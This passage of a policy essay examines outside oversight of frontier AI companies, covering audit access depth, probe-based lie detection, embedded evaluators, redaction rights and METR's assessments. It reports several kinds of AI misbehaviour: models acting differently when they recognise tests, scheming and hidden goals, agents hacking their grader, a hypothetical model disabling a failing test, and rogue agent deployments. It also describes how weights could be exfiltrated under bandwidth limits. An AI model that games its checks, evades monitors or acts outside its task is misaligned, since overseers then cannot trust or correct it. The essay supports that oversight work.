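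An evaluation that lasts 20 business days spans about 28 calendar days. At the first rate, a thief using an evaluator's account could copy the whole file with two weeks to spare. At the second rate, the thief would have 28 GB by the end, which is under 3 percent of the file.

A limit of 1 GB per day barely affects an evaluator who works with text, since a gigabyte holds more than a thousand books, but it does restrict one who wants activations. If a layer produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, a 1,000-token answer yields 20 MB for that layer alone, so the evaluator reaches the limit after 50 answers. Evaluators can avoid this by analyzing the activations on the company's servers and sending out only the scores.

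The calculation also depends on assumptions that a thief can change. Storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality, cuts the time from 1,000 days to 500. Using ten accounts with separate allowances, without that compression, cuts it from 1,000 days to 100, so the limit has to apply to the total data leaving the system. A smaller model with 100 billion parameters, compressed in the same way, would take 50 days to copy through a single account.

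Other stolen information is small enough to fit under any practical limit, such as a compact training method or a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. Limits also don't prevent distillation, because the thief uses answers that the interface is supposed to send. Nor does a network limit stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### How much access an audit needs

Companies and evaluators usually argue about depth of access, but an evaluator with shallow access might make up for it with more queries or better analysis. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for auditors. They gave the probes the model's output alone, then its raw scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with those nearest the output. They also varied the data (number of queries)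 and compute (probe size). They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
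| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers were tiny models that made yes-or-no decisions from five inputs. In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs.

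For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues used a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Detecting swapped answers depended heavily on access. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however much data or compute they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Additional queries stopped helping after about 100, and larger probes rarely helped. Even with access to every layer, the average was only about 0.7. A cryptographic proof would be a better defense against swapped answers because it ties each answer to its prompt.

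Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on transcripts in which a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

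The value of access also varied by model. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral was the only model where deeper layers kept improving the scores and where extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

The probes were much worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on models that denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose, chose a different answer under similar pressure, or lied about themselves. The probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie they did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. Training on more transcripts usually made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes learned features specific to one kind of lie.

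Because the probes were small, a company can draw only limited conclusions from these results. Other methods might do better with the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor could achieve. The finding that compute helps little applies only to swapped answers, with probes of up to 100,000 parameters, and to lies, with probes of up to 30,000. It doesn't apply to an auditor who uses a lot of compute to run the model through long tasks, or who uses another AI model to read the transcripts. Probes also need labeled examples, and an evaluator testing a new model has no collection of its known lies. Some charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the results look better than an auditor should expect.

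### Models that recognize tests

The experiments also do not address the main recent argument for deep access, which is that a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Evaluators can sometimes see this in the model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, names models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose reasoning included speculation about being in a test.

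In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Editing the reasoning could have changed the model's behavior in other ways, but the opposite effects of removing and inserting remarks suggest that recognizing the test made a difference. An evaluator who could only query the model would have recorded only the 13.2 percent rate.

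Reading the reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in Mythos Preview's activations 6.5 percent of the time, but found mentions of a test in its reasoning only 0.8 percent of the time. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have activations, full reasoning traces, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress the internal patterns linked to recognizing tests, it should let outside evaluators do the same. Apollo Research earns its money from evaluations, so it stands to benefit from these demands, but the o3 result is good evidence for at least some of them.

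Goyal and colleagues' finding that one hidden layer provides most of the benefit is consistent with this. Their probes only read the models' internals, whereas the o3 experiment changed what the model was representing internally and measured what it did next. Their results on unfamiliar lies are a reason to want experiments like the one on o3, since a probe trained on one kind of deception may miss another.

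A company can offer these experiments without releasing weights, but it would need an interface that lets evaluators edit the model's reasoning and suppress chosen patterns in its activations while the model runs on the company's servers. In the hypothetical thirty-person project, an evaluator could use the interface to delete the model's remarks about being tested, then count how often the model switches off the test it keeps failing.

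## Placing overseers inside the company

An evaluator who has only an interface to a model can learn only what they think to ask about. In the hypothetical thirty-person project, nobody outside would have asked whether the new model switched off tests, because nobody outside knew it existed. Someone who read the project's tracker every week would have come across the engineer's note without asking for it.

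### Three posts

A safety liaison is a vetted member of the company's own safety staff who joins a restricted project to observe and report on it. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organization but works inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. A resident supervisor does similar work for a government agency. Some bank regulators station supervisors among a bank's employees, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites this practice as a precedent for AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

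| | Safety liaison | Embedded evaluator | Resident supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The head of safety | The outside organization, with the company's approval | A government agency |
| Who vets them | The company | The company | The government |
| Who pays them | The company | The company, or the evaluator's own funders | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees |
| Who can remove them | Senior managers | The company, by ending the agreement | The agency |
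| What they can see | Everything in one project | What the agreement lists | What the law lists |

The evaluator column draws on agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026. The other two columns describe how such posts would probably work.

A liaison is the easiest to arrange. On the project's first day, the company can add to the compartment one person its security staff have already checked. In week seven of the example, a liaison could have told the safety team about the disabled test without revealing the training method. The project lead should have no say in choosing or removing the liaison, and the head of safety should decide the liaison's pay and promotion. Even then, the liaison works for the chief executive, like everyone else on the project.

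An embedded evaluator can tell outsiders what is going on inside the company, but only while the company keeps the agreement in place.

The company can't dismiss a resident supervisor, but creating the post requires a law and an agency whose staff understand training runs. The post also gives the government a close view of methods that its armed forces might want.

Liaisons and embedded evaluators could work well together. If every restricted project has a liaison, the evaluators don't need to join every project. They can read the liaisons' reports, interview the liaisons in private, and enter a project only when something looks wrong. The evaluators do need a complete list of restricted projects, because a project left off the list would have no liaison either.

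### What to settle before anyone arrives

Overseers must be vetted before they can start, so whoever does the vetting can keep people out. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms under which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is sending staff to OpenAI. OpenAI must approve each of them, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those grounds are fair, but a company could interpret them broadly to exclude a critic. An agreement can make that harder by requiring the company to give written reasons for each rejection and to vet replacements in advance.

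The company and the evaluators then have to agree on scope. The simplest method is to list the models that evaluators may examine, but a list of models due for release would have missed the thirty-person project. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead organizes the work around claims. The company states what it believes about the safety of its models, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify each statement. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the means by which its developers align or control it or its successors. A developer should be able to show that:

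1. training did not reward subversion
2. demanding tests find no tendency toward it
3. no model has attempted it during internal deployment
4. the developer would detect reasoning that led to it

The third claim would have led an evaluator to the thirty-person project, because switching off a test may well be an attempt at subversion. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September document in which OpenAI also uses claims, defining a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence. A safety case combines these claims into one argument and must include its assumptions and the remaining risk. A company can avoid scrutiny by claiming very little, so outsiders should help write the list of claims.

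The agreed scope needs to give evaluators access to the places where staff record problems, such as project trackers, monitoring alerts and transcripts from training. It should also let them attend the meetings where staff decide whether to continue a run or start using a model internally. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a good reason to follow such decisions. Engineers who notice alarming reasoning in a model may respond by training it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each fix can be sensible, but enough of them may have much the same effect as training the model to hide what it is doing. Someone who inspects only the training data has to guess why staff added those examples.

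Team size depends on how much work the company is doing at once. If a company has 40 projects, each with a one-hour weekly meeting about what to do with its model, attending them all would take one evaluator's entire week. A team of six could spare that person and still have five people to read transcripts and run tests. Apollo Research expects that testing checkpoints, inspecting training data and reviewing decisions may require different skills, and perhaps different organizations. But each additional person adds an account that a thief could steal, so it makes sense to add people when the work needs a new skill.

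What evaluators find can depend on how long they stay. In the example, a team that stayed for the first six weeks would have left just before the model disabled the test. A four-month stay would have covered both that event and the model's later work on its successor's training code. Short stays are more useful when evaluators can also read older records. Transluce, whose staff will be at OpenAI for six weeks, can read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs.

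Evaluators will sometimes find a lead that falls outside the agreed scope. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Publication gives OpenAI some reason to agree, but it comes at the end, when it may be too late to follow the lead. Alternatively, evaluators could spend a fixed share of their time investigating anything not on a short list of protected assets, and the company would have two working days to object.

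Last, they need a way to raise alarms. Transluce takes disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. This process seems adequate for a disagreement about access but could be too slow for a dangerous model. The model in the example went from disabling a test to writing training code in a month. For emergencies, evaluators and liaisons should know who can stop a run, how to reach that person at night, and how to alert the board at the same time.

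### The September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what the others did. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

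The pledges went well beyond earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the arrangements a year earlier. Outside testers signed nondisclosure agreements, and by default they received only models and information that OpenAI meant to make public or considered ready for production. OpenAI gave some testers more when an evaluation required it, such as early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's reasoning.

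At about the same time, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This promise was more modest, because a company could keep it without letting any outsider work on the inside.

The term "employee-like" is also imprecise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators will observe models during training, follow decisions about them, and talk directly to employees, but it acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see. At a company that compartmentalizes its secrets, an ordinary employee sees very little outside their own work. In the thirty-person example, almost none of the company's employees could open the tracker.

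### The programs compared

Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18 and METR's new access on October 15. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says the METR team has six people. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave them company hardware and a workspace, and let them use its tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team does.

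OpenAI announced four partners on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the length and size of Apollo's embedded pilot.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Six people with company hardware and workspace; access close to that of the internal risk team |
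| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays and promises access comparable to an employee's |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Probably biological risk, the subject of its earlier tests | Anthropic lists it as an evaluator alongside METR and Accenture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
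| OpenAI | METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is also planned |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal; no payment |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Researchers work inside OpenAI with Goodfire's software, mainly to inform OpenAI's staff |

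METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest in the table. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with METR working inside the company, researchers at both organizations remained very unsure how to put it together.

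Giving evaluators the same access as the risk team is a better standard than giving them the same access as an employee, but it can still leave out restricted projects. The company's safety staff had no access to the thirty-person project, so evaluators with the same access would have missed the model too. METR's team would need either a right to enter restricted projects or a liaison in each one.

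Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, but few details of the arrangement have been published. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, the company offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each evaluation. These include source code, checkpoints, training data and conversations with engineers. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

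#### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI has given two main reasons for limiting access in this way. In 2025, it wrote that sensitive kinds of access require strict security measures, which it updates as models become more capable. In the September document that Constantin describes, it expected several assessors to take different parts of a safety case, according to their expertise. OpenAI also treats these agreements as a first phase. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access.

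Mowshowitz welcomes the program and calls the partners credible, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the program as meeting the White House Accord and doesn't mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz reads as a retreat. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that by early December Apollo Research was publicly complaining that OpenAI had read its scope too narrowly, and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

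The security argument is sound for compact training methods, but it is a weaker reason to limit how many models or runs an evaluator can examine. An evaluator who has seen transcripts and monitoring records from one run usually learns few new secrets from the same kinds of records for another, and OpenAI can cap how much data leaves its systems. Dividing the work by expertise is also sensible, provided that someone is responsible for any issues that no part covers.

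Probably none of them would cover the thirty-person project. It isn't OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR would not examine it. Transluce would see it only if OpenAI included the project's model in its handful of models. Apollo Research's claim about internal deployment ought to cover it, but would do so only if OpenAI interprets "internal deployment" to include small research projects.

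Goodfire is also an odd fit for the program, for a different reason. Its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but Goodfire's main task is to help the people whose decisions an overseer is supposed to check.

### A visit compared with a stay

An outside investigator who visits a company can do much less than an overseer placed inside it, as the investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows. Amodei writes that in this incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader, the program that scored their performance. The three outside researchers who investigated it had six days at OpenAI and seven agreed questions.

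That comes to 18 working days between them, or about two and a half for each question. A visitor who thinks of an eighth question on day five has to negotiate for it and answer it before leaving. Apollo Research's six people will have roughly 500 working days over four months, if all of them work full time. They can notice a pattern in the first month, design a test for it in the second, and run the test on a newer checkpoint in the third.

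Visits do have advantages. The investigators knew that something had gone wrong and roughly where to look, while a resident team can spend months looking in the wrong place. A short list of questions also exposes fewer secrets, and the company can assemble the records and staff needed to answer it. Visits are therefore a reasonable way to investigate a known incident, but not to discover one that the company has missed or kept quiet about, because nobody would know to arrange a visit.

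### Whether testing the final model misses such failures

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research gives three reasons why that is too little:

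- A model can do serious harm during internal deployment, for example by sabotaging its successor.
- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs.
- Models can recognize tests and behave differently in them.

A test just before release comes too late to prevent damage that a model does while the company is still developing it. The test could still help prevent another incident by revealing the same tendency in the finished model, unless later training had removed or hidden it.

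But outsiders can test models early without working inside the company. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research itself recommends that companies immediately try running a fixed set of evaluators' tests on their own checkpoints and sending back the transcripts. Such tests would have given warning of the breach only if at least one had resembled the real situation, in which many agents worked together and had a way to reach outside systems.

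The second reason is the best argument for having evaluators there in person. They cannot learn from querying a model whether monitors cover it or what staff do when an alert goes off. To find that out, they have to read the alerts, follow up on some of them and ask the people on duty.

It is much less certain that an embedded team would have prevented the breach. The team would have needed access to the right run and a reason to look at it before the attack. Earlier transcripts might have shown agents tampering with the grader, and a team reading them promptly might have raised the alarm. A team that read them a week late would have discovered the breach sooner than a visitor could have, but too late to stop it. METR's current agreement covers one run, so a similar incident in another run could fall outside it.

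#### Models that hide their goals

Apollo Research's more ambitious case for watching training concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model can pass good tests of the final model only if it is careful enough not to misbehave when it might get caught, and its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to work out how it would act in other situations.

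Training records help if the scheming was easier to see earlier. For instance, a model might reason openly about fooling its grader halfway through training, then stop writing such thoughts down but keep acting on them. Apollo Research thinks it likely that scheming is substantially easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain. It also concedes that scheming could develop without ever becoming visible, in which case neither approach would work.

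Apollo Research says that schemers have not emerged outside experiments, so there is no real case yet that would settle the question. Researchers could test part of the argument by training a hidden goal into a small model, then giving one team the final checkpoint and another all the checkpoints from training. The case for reviewing training would be weaker if the second team were no better at finding the goal. A much better result would be encouraging, though a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

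Apollo Research proposes expanding access gradually, because evaluators can't develop good methods without seeing training runs, and companies are reluctant to show runs to evaluators whose methods are unproven. Evaluators would begin by testing intermediate checkpoints. They would then inspect training data, starting with data from an old run or from between two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently. A company could also run the evaluators' search prompts over its data and return only the scores and the highest-scoring examples. Reviewing the decisions staff made during a run would reveal fewer secrets than inspecting the data, but nobody yet knows which patterns of decisions should cause concern.

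Evaluators inside the company can work while training continues, so they need not delay the launch, which is a bigger obstacle for tests before release. Apollo Research doubts, however, that companies will invite them in to get free debugging. Developers already look hard for faults that make a model less useful, and they know their systems far better than any outsider does. They have less reason to look for faults that leave the product working well.

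## Deciding what overseers may report and to whom

When an overseer inside the company finds a fault, someone has to decide whom to tell and in how much detail. In the hypothetical thirty-person project, four groups need to know that the model switched off a test, and each would use that information differently.

| Audience | What they decide | What they should receive | What can stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
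| Project leads | How to repair the test and retrain the model | Transcripts, the checkpoint, the training tasks involved | Names of staff who spoke in confidence |
| Board | Whether staff may go on using the model | What the model did, how often, what it could have changed, whether the repair worked | How the training method works |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate or step in | The board's version, with dates and the board's decision | The method, unless the regulator needs it and can keep it safe |
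| Public | How far to trust the company | That a model in internal use disabled a test, how serious the evaluators think this is, what the company changed | Project name, exact scores, the method |

The evaluator should write all four versions, because a project lead who summarized the finding for the board would be summarizing a criticism of their own project. The leads and the board should get their versions on the same day, so the leads can correct factual errors but can't get the finding softened before the board sees it.

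The shorter, public version of a report can be vaguer than the private one, but it shouldn't sound more certain, because it can then mislead readers even if every word is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In public, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It's hard to see what secret that wording would have revealed.

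### What the contracts allow

A redaction right is a company's contractual right to remove material from an evaluator's report before publication. Some companies have held a stronger right. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post before METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The terms that METR and Transluce described in November are less restrictive.

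| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended significantly on the removed material | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Unreleased models | METR reviewed performance data on them | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
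| The full version | Anthropic has refused it to a UK parliamentary committee | Transluce gives it to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Both agreements allow redaction on very broad grounds, since nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Anthropic gave METR a much narrower reason for its cuts in November, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A contract could limit redaction to that kind of information, hazardous findings and personal data. It could also bar the company from redacting the evaluator's overall conclusions. METR says it was able to share its highest-level conclusions freely.

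OpenAI's rule on internal-only models is more worrying than its redaction right. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it may publish only about released models. Nobody plans to release the model in the thirty-person project, so Transluce could not publish any results about it, even if they contained no secrets.

Readers can allow for a gap in the evidence only if they know about it, so evaluators need the right to say that the company removed something and whether it mattered. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Even with these rights, the evaluator still decides which cuts matter. It would be safer to mark every cut where it occurs and give its general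 subject, so that readers can judge for themselves.

Evaluators also rely on what employees tell them, and an employee may be wrong or may know only one team's habits. Under an attestation clause, the company confirms in writing that such statements are accurate. OpenAI lists "employee discussions and attestation" among its protocols for embedded assessments. Once it has attested to an awkward fact, the company can't later dismiss it as one engineer's misunderstanding. But managers may learn who said what, or replace a frank answer with a bland one. Evaluators can reduce both risks by submitting a list of facts without names and by keeping the original answer when the company's correction differs.

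Companies have good reason to want some delay before publication, because if an evaluator finds a way around their monitoring, they need time to fix the flaw before others read about it. OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods" for this purpose. But 90 days would be far too long in the example, where the model was writing its successor's training code within a month. The contract should set a maximum delay and exempt reports to the board and the regulator from any delay.

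Transluce's objections to redactions go through the same steps as its complaints about access, ending with the Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees OpenAI but is part of the OpenAI Foundation, so no outsider rules on the dispute. An agreement also needs a default for disputes that nobody resolves in time. A sensible default would be for the evaluator to publish on the agreed date, with the passage blacked out and labeled as disputed.

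### The negotiations of October 2026

Both companies had promised evaluators more freedom than they first offered in private. In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the parties had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once.

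Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that until at least October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but new firms must get its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it was seeking only to remove secret details, not to approve entire reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

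Anthropic's exception for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm may well misunderstand a training run, but Anthropic could correct that by checking facts and publishing a reply. Readers also have less reason to trust a firm with no record of criticizing AI companies, so requiring Anthropic's sign-off hurts credibility most for new firms, which are the ones Anthropic wants to apply it to.

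Cooling-off periods are a more direct way to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a rival than control over what they publish, so such control isn't needed for that purpose. Staff would find it harder to speak candidly if another employee sat in on their interviews, so any observer should be there only when evaluators handle material such as training methods.

Sometimes, though, the fact that shows a risk is also a secret. Another person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

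### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment was an early and hard test of these terms. METR was assessing how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the best evidence was information that a competitor would want.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees, read Anthropic's private risk report, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power for training, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased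 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

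METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

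Readers can still check part of the work by collecting public test scores for Anthropic's released models and seeing whether progress has sped up since October 2025. METR also showed that its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two explanations for that lower figure, both of which readers can assess: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

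The 80 percent figure is much harder to check, because it depends on how research happens inside the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Anthropic has seen all the evidence, so its agreement gives those conclusions some support, but a company seeking investment has little reason to dispute a finding that it is speeding up.

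Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible. Evidence of why research has sped up could help a rival do the same, and Anthropic had said in October that it considers compute and training information commercially sensitive. But outsiders can't tell whether that reason applies to each cut. METR told readers which missing evidence mattered. It would help if evaluators could also say, for each important cut, whether they agreed that publishing the material would speed up rivals.

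#### Judgments without the evidence

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because the science of losing control of AI is too immature for anyone to rely on an evaluator's verdict alone. Cotra works at METR but writes in a personal capacity. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety practices mainly from what each publishes. Published evidence also brings in scientists who don't profit from faster development. It also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

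Cotra concedes that limited staff time and redactions rule out complete openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the events about as well as she can, which could not be said of the November assessment.

The difference probably has a lot to do with the subject. An account of how agents broke into another company's systems helps rivals avoid the same accident, but an account of why Anthropic's research is accelerating may help them accelerate too. Cotra's argument therefore works best for evidence about safeguards and incidents. Publishing evidence about the speed of research could worsen the race that worries the evaluators, so a confidential reader is more useful for that evidence.

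### The report on four companies

METR had tried different terms in the spring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

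METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not yet make these deployments highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week ahead as a courtesy, and made small changes to improve accuracy or add information. This made METR more independent, but not in all of its work. A month later, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the GPT-5.6 Sol post.

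In exchange, each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Apparently, a company could have read its private report, disliked it and withdrawn without the public ever knowing that it took part. Readers know that these four companies stayed but not whether a fifth left, so they can infer little about the rest of the industry from the absence of a worse finding. METR may have had to offer this option to get any company to join a pilot. In later rounds, it could let companies leave silently only until they receive their private report, and name any that leave after that.

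The redaction terms were also weaker than in November. METR noted a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says the companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note. Because METR depends on good relations with the companies, it chose to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and is unusually candid about all this. But an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill may never use its right to appeal, which is a good reason to send every important redaction to a neutral reviewer automatically.

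### A channel for staff

Employees often know where evaluators should look, and they can be punished for telling them. OpenAI dismissed researchers over sharing information with METR. Each side in such a case has a reasonable argument.

A company can't let each employee decide which secrets to give to outsiders. Even a trustworthy evaluator may have weaker security than the company, and the next employee may choose a worse recipient. But an evaluator that hears only what managers approve is a poor check on those managers. METR has handled OpenAI's confidential information under a nondisclosure agreement, so sharing information with it is very different from sharing it with a competitor or the press.

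An authorized channel would settle most of this before anyone's job is at stake. The company would name the evaluators that staff may approach without asking a manager, and list the few things staff may not hand over, such as weights and the details of training methods. The engineer in the thirty-person project could then show an evaluator her note about the disabled test. If managers thought she had gone too far, someone outside her chain of command would decide whether she had, and she would keep her job in the meantime. Without written rules, one dismissal can discourage staff even from conversations that the company would have allowed.

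### A full report in confidence and a shorter one in public

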